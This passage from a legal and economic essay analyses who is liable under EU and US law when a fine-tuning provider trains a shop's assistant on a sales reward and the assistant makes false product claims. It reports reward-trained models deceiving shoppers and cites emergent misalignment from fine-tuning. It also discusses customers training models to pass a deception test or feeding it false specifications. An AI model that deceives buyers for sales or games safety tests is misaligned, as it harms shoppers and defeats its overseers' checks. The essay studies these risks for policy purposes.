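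which is more than 5,500 times below the line. Reinforcement and rejection fine-tuning need more, because the model has to write the answers first, at about two operations per parameter per token. Comparing each answer with the original model for a drift penalty takes roughly another two.

| Job on a 100-billion-parameter model | Operations | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the shop's 1,200 conversations, at 1,000 tokens each | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million times |
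| Supervised fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 5,500 times |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning on a billion tokens of the model's answers, with a drift penalty | 10²¹ | 3,300 times |
| Rejection fine-tuning on a billion tokens, keeping one answer in eight | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1,500 times |

To cross the threshold with supervised fine-tuning, a customer would need about a third as much text as the developer used for the original training. In this example, that is about 5.6 trillion tokens, which is more than any shop's conversations contain.

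Customers often do not know how many operations the developer used to train the model. If they cannot estimate the number, they can use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The billion-token job in the second row would still use 55 times fewer operations than the lower threshold.

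The European Commission intended few businesses that modify a model to become providers. Its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and a spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that businesses making small changes should not carry the full burden. That is sensible for duties such as documenting training data, since a shop that taught a model its house style would gain little from writing a technical file on it.

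The amount of computing used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to its honesty, though, since training on 6,000 examples was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle treat a smaller change as significant. But a model that makes more deceptive claims about shoes has not clearly become more general, more capable or more dangerous on a large scale.

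The rule also does not cover developers that fine-tune their own models. It applies only to downstream companies, and the Commission treats a developer's own later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025). If OpenAI fine-tunes its own model for the shop, nobody becomes the provider of a new model, whether OpenAI or the shop is regarded as having made the change. If Amazon trains a Qwen model for the shop, both are downstream of Alibaba, but the job is still too small to make either a provider. Even a company whose modification was large enough would have duties only for that modification.

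### When a false claim injures someone

The runner with the broken wrist could sue under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product.

The new rules apply only to products marketed or first used after 9 December 2026, so the old rules would normally still cover the shop's existing assistant. However, a substantially modified product counts as new from the moment of the change, even if the change is made through a software update. Retraining the assistant in January 2027 could therefore bring it under the new rules.

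National law may also lag behind the directive. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. A directive does not normally create duties between private parties by itself, so an Austrian runner might have to rely on the older law for a while.

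A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. An assistant that promises grip on wet rock without any basis arguably fails that test. The usual notice that AI can make mistakes would not protect the shop from liability, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The companies' best reply is that the runner relied on information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper reader suffered a skin reaction after following a printed tip that mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The runner would argue that, unlike a newspaper, an assistant is software, and that the fault was in how the companies trained it. The directive's preamble supports her, because it makes manufacturers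 liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. An American court accepted a comparable distinction in *Garcia*, but European courts have yet to apply the new directive to a chatbot's output.

If the shoe carries the shop's own brand, the runner has a simpler argument. A court judging a product's safety must consider how the seller presented it, so she could claim that the shoe itself was defective because the shop's assistant had promised grip that the shoe lacked.

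### Who counts as the manufacturer

The shop is a manufacturer of the assistant if it had the assistant made or put its own name on it. The provider can be liable as the manufacturer of a component, the fine-tuned model, if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. If both are liable, the runner can collect the full amount from either. If she had a €20,000 claim and the shop went bankrupt, she could still recover all of it from the provider, even if the shop was mostly to blame.

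As a defence, a component maker can prove that the defect in the finished product came from that product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. The provider would argue that the shop's grader was such an instruction. The runner could answer that the provider designed a service that would train on any grader without checking what it rewarded, so the defect did not come only from the shop. The defence looks strongest if the provider warned the shop about sales rewards and offered an accuracy check that the shop declined.

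The liability of the base model's developer may depend on whether it controlled later modifications. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it marketed the product, but not if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control. Anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer instead.

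Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

If a shop trains a general assistant to maximise sales, the training could meet both conditions for a substantial modification. But a developer that sells fine-tuning should have considered such uses in its risk assessment. If it did, the training might not count as a substantial modification, and the shop would not become a manufacturer through the training alone.

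### Is fine-tuning within the developer's control?

Under the directive, a manufacturer's control covers modifications that it performs itself and those by others that it authorises or consents to. A manufacturer also keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, had mentioned only authorising a modification, so the legislators widened the definition during negotiations.

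Under this wording, fine-tuning through a developer's own service is within the developer's control. OpenAI, for example, runs the training on its own computers, has authorised it by contract, keeps the resulting weights and can stop serving the model. It therefore could not argue that the defect arose after the model left its control.

The opposing argument is that the developer did not consent to the shop's modification. OpenAI authorised training but banned deception, and the shop chose the data and the reward. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another company's component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. A developer could argue that the same applies to rewards chosen by customers. If a court agreed, the shop would be liable as the company that modified the model, and the developer could defend itself by proving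 that the original model had been sound.

The first answer is stronger when the developer runs the fine-tuning job, because the definition is based on who performed or authorised the modification, not who wanted its result, and the passage about technical possibility concerns adding components. The second answer becomes more persuasive as the developer's role shrinks.

| Who trains the model | Is the training within the developer's control? | Who is most exposed |
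|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains its own model | Probably, since OpenAI performs it | OpenAI and the shop |
| Microsoft trains OpenAI's model | Probably, since OpenAI allows it | Microsoft, OpenAI and the shop |
| Amazon trains Alibaba's Qwen | Doubtful, since Alibaba's only role is a general licence | Amazon and the shop |
| The shop trains a downloaded model | Doubtful, for the same reason | The shop |

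The developer of an open-weight model may also avoid liability, because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model to attract paying customers might not qualify for this exemption. Even if the developer is exempt, a business that builds the model into a commercial product remains liable for the model's defects.

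### Evidence and contracts

The runner would have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the companies would hold most of the evidence. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order them to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the grader, the scored answers and any test results, with protection for trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example.

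Companies can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. El and Zou published their sales experiment in 2025, so a provider would struggle to argue in 2027 that nobody could have discovered the problem.

A contract cannot limit what the companies owe the runner, so the cap in OpenAI's standard terms would not apply to her. The shop's promise to cover OpenAI's costs could still decide who finally pays, subject to national law. The European Union's directive lets a small software supplier agree with the company using its component that the company will not seek repayment from the supplier, but OpenAI and Amazon are much too large to qualify.

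### Which losses count

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used only for work, and loss of data not used for work. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which could help a user who became ill after months with a chatbot trained for retention. The runner could claim her medical costs and lost wages. If the assistant had falsely told a shopper that a waterproofing spray was safe for leather, and the spray ruined her sofa, she could claim for the sofa. Januschewsky points out that owners no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, as they did under the old rules.

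These rules do not impose liability for purely financial loss, which is most of the harm from deceptive selling, so the shopper who paid €50 too much gets nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that handle money. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, even if the company was not at fault, but it is not liable if the agent only loses the customer's money.

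### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over a company's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Claims could have included financial loss where national law allowed it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

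The shopper's claim against the provider therefore depends on each country's general law on fault. French law fairly readily allows compensation for financial harm caused by carelessness, while German law usually allows it only if the defendant broke a law meant to protect the victim or acted deliberately and immorally. The shopper would also have to show that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it broke that duty by training on the shop's reward, and that this caused the false claim.

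The withdrawn directive would have removed only part of this difficulty. A shoe assistant is not high-risk, so the shopper could not have used the disclosure rule. The court would have presumed causation only if proving it would have been excessively difficult for her, and she would still have had to prove the provider's fault. The directive also would not have created a right to compensation for financial loss in countries that lack one.

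*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

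Neither side's argument quite fits the shopper's case. The new product-liability rules already treat AI that injures someone much as they treat the exploding charger, so the main gap is in compensation for other losses. The AI Act does not fill that gap, because it punishes companies without compensating their victims. Van Sparrentak also wants a liability law that covers how companies develop and test AI. Such a law could apply to a provider that trained a model on a sales reward without checking for false claims, but it would help the shopper only if it also covered financial loss.

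## How responsibility should be divided

American and European law both make the shop liable for what its assistant tells shoppers, but what the provider that trained the assistant owes is much less certain. Scholars, companies and campaigners defend four answers: the shop bears the cost alone, the provider bears it, they share it, or the provider pays only if it knew about the deception or skipped a legally required test. Most of this debate concerns AI developers and the businesses that use their finished models. Fine-tuning is a harder case because the provider changes the model on the shop's instructions.

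### What a precaution is worth

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should put the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In an encyclopedia chapter on the economics of liability, Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that if everyone could bargain freely beforehand, they would agree that this party should take the precaution. A shopper cannot negotiate with a shop's AI supplier before asking about a shoe, so a court has to assign the cost. The principle works best when care by one party is enough, but when both need to take care, the law has to give both a reason to do so.

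A related test decides whether someone was careless. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, considered a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand, a federal judge, reasoned that an owner is at fault if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Precautions rarely remove a risk completely, so P should mean the reduction in probability that the precaution brings, as *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* points out. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard in working hours, and left it to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

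An invented example shows how both ideas apply to fine-tuning. Suppose that 5 per cent of the models a provider trains on sales turn out to be deceptive, and that each deceptive model costs buyers $200,000, or $50 for each of 4,000 people. A test catches 60 per cent of these models before release. Testing then prevents an average loss of

0.05 × 0.60 × $200,000 = $6,000 per job

The test costs $2 million to build and $500 to run on each model.

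| Jobs tested | Cost of testing per job | Loss prevented per job |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $10,500 | $6,000 |
| 364 | $5,995 | $6,000 |
| 1,000 | $2,500 | $6,000 |
| 10,000 | $700 | $6,000 |

By Hand's formula, a provider with 1,000 jobs would be careless not to test, while a provider with 200 would not.

Suppose the shop could also pay $2,000 to have someone check a few hundred of its assistant's replies against the catalogue, and that this would catch 40 per cent of deceptive models, preventing an average loss of $4,000. The shop is the cheapest cost avoider if the provider has only 200 jobs, but with 1,000 jobs the provider is, because its test then saves $3,500 more than it costs, compared with $2,000 for the shop's check. Doing both would be wasteful if the two checks miss models independently of each other, because adding the shop's check to the provider's test would cost $2,000 and prevent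 only another $1,600 of loss.

Nobody has published real data for these figures, and the least certain is the assumption that 5 per cent of sales models are deceptive. If only 1 per cent were, the provider would need more than about 2,850 jobs to justify the test. Even if each false alarm cost an honest customer $10,000 in delay, the test would still be worth its cost across 1,000 jobs unless it wrongly stopped more than about 37 per cent of the honest models.

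### The case for making the customer pay

The shop chose to reward sales and knows what its shoes are made of. In the example, it also makes an extra $200,000 from misled buyers, while the provider earns a few thousand dollars in fees whether or not the assistant tells the truth.

The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (2024) applies Calabresi's principle to financial firms. The libertarian think tank argues that a broker using a generic AI model is far better placed than the developer to prevent breaches of securities law, partly because the broker has a compliance team. This is convincing for a generic model, but less so when the provider has retrained the model on the broker's own reward. The point about compliance teams also doesn't apply to customers without one, such as a small shoe shop.

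Zhang (2026) argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law is wrong to treat fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Because fine-tuning changes what the model does and the risks it carries, Zhang would assign liability according to who controls that change, and would also require companies to disclose risks and keep records. Under this principle, liability clearly falls on a shop that trains a downloaded model. On a hosted service, the shop controls the reward and the provider controls the training, so the principle alone does not settle which of them is liable.

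The law professor Mark Lemley also expects liability to fall generally on the company that deploys a model. According to Stanford Law School's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* (2024), he added that the deploying company might have a claim against the company that trained the model, depending on what fine-tuning it did itself. OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms favour providers more, since they leave the customer to test the model in use.

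*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) makes the best economic argument for this position, using products such as guns and lawnmowers. In their model, making only the product's user liable gives the best possible result if the user can pay for all the harm. The user then takes proper care, pays extra for a safer product, and buys no more of it than is worth the risk. By the same reasoning, a shop that was fully liable for its fine-tuned model would look for a provider that tests for deception and would gladly pay the $2,500.

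But Hay and Spier assume that buyers can see how safe a product is, and a shop cannot easily tell whether a provider's test works. The shop is also unlikely to pay for all the harm, because few people sue over $50. If 40 of the 4,000 buyers claimed, the shop would pay $2,000. At a 5 per cent chance of deception, its expected cost would be $100, far too little to justify a $2,000 check. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe a remedy in which damages are multiplied by the inverse of the share of victims who recover. Here the multiple would be 100, and no court is likely to award that much. Joint lawsuits and public enforcement are more realistic ways to make the shop pay for all the harm.

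### The case for making the provider pay

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that Calabresi's principle of placing liability on the cheapest cost avoider misleads courts when they apply it to AI. The person closest to the injury, such as a doctor or loan officer, looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has little control over the system that caused it. Segal would concentrate liability on whoever can best observe and manage the risk at scale. To identify that party, Segal suggests looking at who controls the training data, model architecture and monitoring systems, and who can see risks across a whole population.

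Fine-tuning splits these powers. The shop supplies the data and the reward, but the provider controls the rest, and only the provider can compare fine-tuning jobs across customers. If 50 of its 1,000 sales models invented product features, the provider could recognise a pattern, while each of the 50 shops would see only a single odd mistake. That is a better reason to hold the provider liable than its ownership of the computers. *Surgery* (2026), a technical paper on customers who upload harmful data, says that hosted fine-tuning "places complete responsibility for ensuring safety on the service provider". It gives no argument for excusing the customer, and excusing one who uploads harmful data on purpose seems hard to justify.

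Consumer advocates have made a similar case for developers in general. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) endorsed the AI LEAD Act, the proposed federal liability law, and quoted Senator Josh Hawley's comparison of AI to a defective toy car, whose maker a child's parents can sue. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that clear liability would let consumers seek redress and give developers a reason to design responsibly from the start. Hawley's comparison fits a chatbot that everyone receives in the same form. A provider that fine-tunes a model is more like a toymaker who alters a car to a shop's specifications, and those specifications may be what makes the car dangerous.

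De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, drop the assumption that users can see how safe a product is. In their economic model, an AI developer decides how much to spend on accuracy, and an expert such as a doctor decides whether to check the AI's recommendation before acting on it. The expert cannot observe the spending, so only liability gives the developer a reason to invest. Making the expert liable is better only when that is needed to get the expert to check the recommendation. Once the technology is accurate enough that checking is unnecessary, the developer should be liable.

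That favours the provider in the shoe case, because the assistant answers shoppers directly and nobody checks each reply. But in De Chiara and colleagues' model the user cannot make the AI less truthful, whereas the shop can through its reward. Their model also shows that better technology can backfire by discouraging people from making checks that are still worthwhile. Similarly, a shop that relied on the provider's test might stop keeping its catalogue accurate, even though the test depends on it.

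Small providers could object to the cost of testing. ACT, a trade group for app developers, says it promotes a framework that assigns responsibility according to each company's knowledge and capacity. On the invented figures, a provider with 200 jobs should not build its own test, but five such providers could share one and each pay $2,500 a job, the same as the large provider. An outside testing firm or a public body could also build the shared test.

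Privacy is a weaker objection, because a test with simulated buyers doesn't use real shoppers' conversations, and most of the product facts it needs are already on the shop's website. The provider could also keep the transcripts as the kind of record Zhang calls for.

Liability can also drive away careful customers. Suppose a provider has 90 careful customers, who cause no harm, and ten careless ones, who each cause an expected $10,000 of harm. If the provider is liable for that harm and cannot tell the customers apart, it has to add $1,000 to each customer's bill. If half of the careful customers then leave, the charge for those who remain rises to about $1,800. The careless ones may stay because deceptive assistants make them more money. Hay and Spier show that when harmful users are less sensitive to price than safe ones, making the manufacturer pay can be worse for society than making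 only the user pay. A test weakens this objection because it lets the provider refuse the careless customers or charge only them.

### Sharing the cost

If both companies are liable, the shopper does not have to work out whether the reward, the training or the base model caused the false claim. She can collect damages from either company, and the two can settle between themselves how much each pays. European product-liability law already works this way for injuries. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill that separates developers, deployers and distributors. A distributor is a business that makes a frontier model or something derived from it available to others, for instance by hosting it or fine-tuning it for resale. This definition would explicitly cover many hosts, though a host that trains only small open-weight models might fall outside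 a bill about frontier AI.

How the companies divide the bill affects whether they take precautions. If the law always charged each of them half, the provider's test would save it only $3,000 per job instead of $6,000. A provider with 700 jobs would then skip the test, which costs about $3,360 per job, even though it prevents far more harm than it costs. Any provider with between 364 and 800 jobs would make the same mistake. Schäfer and Schönenberger reach the same conclusion for fixed shares of any size. Shares that depend on fault avoid the problem because a company that skips a worthwhile precaution pays more.

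Contracts can override this division of responsibility. For example, the shop could end up paying both shares under its indemnity to OpenAI. A reader of Hyperdimensional, AI policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter, also objected that injured third parties never signed such contracts. A promise from the provider to protect the customer might help. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that when Microsoft promises to protect customers against copyright claims, it also commits to investing in avoiding infringement. A provider that made the same promise about false product claims would have a similar reason to test for them.

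When a customer cannot cover the full loss, Hay and Spier favour making the customer pay as much as it can and the manufacturer pay the rest. If a shop with $50,000 caused the $200,000 loss, the provider would pay $150,000. The shop would still take less care than it should, but more than if the provider paid everything. The provider would also have good reason to test. The risk is again that careful customers leave if the provider cannot identify the careless ones.

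### A safe harbour for providers that test

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. Here, a provider would run a defined test for deception, withhold any model that failed and keep the test results. It would be liable only if it skipped the test or carried on after learning that a model was deceiving people. The shop would remain liable for whatever the test missed.

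The main reason for a safe harbour is that companies may otherwise avoid testing for fear of what the results would prove. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that bad results can help show that a product caused the harm and can expose the company to punitive damages. But test results can also help a company, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises AI companies to record theirs as a crucial defence. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI has relied on its pre-release tests to defend itself in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A provider deciding whether to start testing cannot know whether the results will help or hurt it more, and a safe harbour would settle the decision in favour of testing.

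Ramakrishnan defends negligence, the rule that a company pays only if it was careless, over strict liability, but does not propose a safe harbour. Negligence gives a company that cannot pay for all the harm a stronger reason to reduce it. Suppose a provider with $100 million in assets can release either a model that might cause $200 million of harm or one that might cause $1 billion. Under strict liability, either amount of harm would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer model improves its chance of avoiding liability altogether. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) also found, in an economic model of an algorithm and a human operator, that negligence generally gives the best outcome where courts can apply it.

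Courts may find this division of responsibility hard to apply. An essay on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by Reason, warns that companies could abandon useful designs if they expect juries to side with injured people and call even the best design unreasonable. The essay concerns defamation, where a judge or jury has to decide whether a safer program was possible. With a defined test, they would have to decide only whether the provider ran it, which is simpler.

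This precision is also a weakness. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that a company will meet a legal standard of care but has no reason to exceed it, even when the standard is too low. A provider with a safe harbour for using a test that catches 60 per cent of deceptive models would gain nothing in court from using one that catches 80 per cent. Customers could also learn the test's questions and train their models to pass, so an outside body would have to update the test and keep some questions secret. Ramakrishnan similarly concludes that liability is not enough, and that government or neutral experts should check how developers investigate risks.

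Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model malfunctions egregiously, without further proof from the victim. The duty of care would extend to financial harm if the model behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong. A shopper who lost $50 because the model described a lining that didn't exist might then have a claim against the provider, which she mostly lacks today. If this inference were combined with a safe harbour, the provider would have to pay unless it could produce its test record. This seems fairer than asking the shopper to find out what happened inside a training service she has never heard of.

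### Five hard cases

The table shows who would pay under each rule if the assistant had misled the shopper. In the last column, the provider is liable only if it knew of the deception or skipped the test.

| Case | Customer liable | Provider liable | Both liable | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer hides its metric | Customer | Provider | Either, then the customer repays the provider | Customer, if the provider tested the model |
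| Host never sees the grader | Customer | Host | Either | Customer, if the host tested the model |
| Customer takes the weights away | Customer | Provider, which can no longer stop the model | Either | Customer, if the model passed before it left |
| Customer cannot pay | Nobody, so the shopper bears the loss | Provider | Provider | Provider if at fault, otherwise nobody |
| Deception is accidental | Customer | Provider | Either | Customer, if the provider tested the model |

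A shop that hides its metric may also send false specifications so that its model passes the test. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to treat this shop differently from a careless one. Designing a product to prevent mistakes is often worthwhile, because a single change can spare all its users constant care. Designing against malice is seldom worthwhile, because a malicious user can adapt, and could refrain from malice with almost no effort. The provider's test is therefore a sensible defence against accidental deception, and a shop that cheats the test should bear full liability.

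A host that never sees the customer's grader, as can happen on Bedrock, can still test the finished model, which weakens ignorance as an excuse. If liability depended only on what the host knew, hosts would benefit from designing their services to learn as little as possible. A duty to test the model's answers removes that advantage without forcing the customer to reveal how it predicts sales.

If a customer takes the weights, a test before the handover shows only how the model behaved at the time. The customer can retrain it the next day, and the provider should not be held responsible for that. Others may also reuse the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes how organisations reuse fine-tuned open-weight models from public sites without repeating the original safety training, and often without full information about how the supplier trained them. A provider could at least send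 the test report with the weights, so that the next user knows which tests the model passed and when.

A safe harbour is most difficult to apply when the shop cannot pay. In the example, the test misses 40 per cent of deceptive models, leaving an expected loss of $4,000 per job. If the provider has met every legal requirement and the shop is bankrupt, buyers bear that loss. Legislators could require shops to carry insurance, which would compensate buyers and make risky training more expensive. Hay and Spier caution that compulsory insurance does not by itself make users more careful or lead manufacturers to build safer products, so insurance would have to supplement the test.

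Accidental deception is probably the most common case, since a shop that rewards a model for sales usually doesn't want it to lie. The shop still has to repay its customers, but the provider is more likely than the shop to know that rewarding sales can teach a model to invent facts. A warning beside the box where customers enter their graders would cost little. If writing and maintaining it cost $10,000 across 1,000 jobs, or $10 per job, it would pay for itself if it prevented one in every thousand deceptive models that would otherwise appear. Under Hand's formula, a provider of any size would struggle to justify omitting the warning.

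### Customers who train elsewhere

Customers may avoid any duty placed on providers by moving to a host that ignores it, or by training an open-weight model on rented machines where nobody checks. This is a serious objection, but testing can still be worthwhile. In the example, a provider with 1,000 jobs spends $2,500 per job to prevent $6,000 of harm per job. If some of the shops whose models fail retrain them elsewhere and release them, the harm prevented falls in proportion. The test remains worthwhile unless more than 58 per cent of those shops do so. Shops that deceived people by accident have little reason to retrain elsewhere once they know about the problem, but shops that wanted a deceptive model do. Whether the share exceeds 58 per cent therefore depends on how many of each there are.

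OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning moves customers off the service regardless of any such duty. Its notice to developers gives no reason, but Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email OpenAI sent them. The email says that newer models follow instructions better, that prompting is "now cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses need fine-tuning. Sawers also reports that Google still offers managed fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon for Claude.

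Whether the risk grows depends on where OpenAI's customers go. Those who switch to written instructions avoid the danger of training on sales, although researchers have found that models told to push a product do so effectively. Those who move to Microsoft, Google or Amazon still have a provider that could run a test. The greatest concern is the group that Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, describes in Sawers' article as a small elite. These companies have their own engineers and computers and are training more than ever, in continuous loops on their live products. This kind of training is the most likely to use business metrics, and no outside provider is involved that could run a test. Sawers wrote for Tessl, which sells evaluation tools, and neither Sawers nor Voss gives figures for how many customers chose each option.

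OpenAI's published checks did not cover false product claims, so the withdrawal removes less protection than it might seem to. The loss of scale matters more. If one provider's 1,000 sales jobs were split evenly among five hosts and each host built its own test, the cost of testing would rise from $2,500 to $10,500 per job, and none of the five tests would be worthwhile. This strengthens the case for a shared test.

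A shared test could also cover companies that use no provider. Legislators could place the duty on whoever offers a sales-trained model to the public, instead of on whoever sells the training. A shop that trained a downloaded model would then have to buy the test or show that it had done something equivalent, while a shop on Bedrock could rely on Amazon's result. Enforcement would be harder, since a regulator can inspect a dozen hosts more easily than thousands of shops. But a misled shopper knows whose assistant she was talking to, whereas the victim of a cyberattack, as Ramakrishnan notes, may struggle to prove which open-weight model the attacker used. The shop's liability to the shopper is also the same wherever it trained the model.
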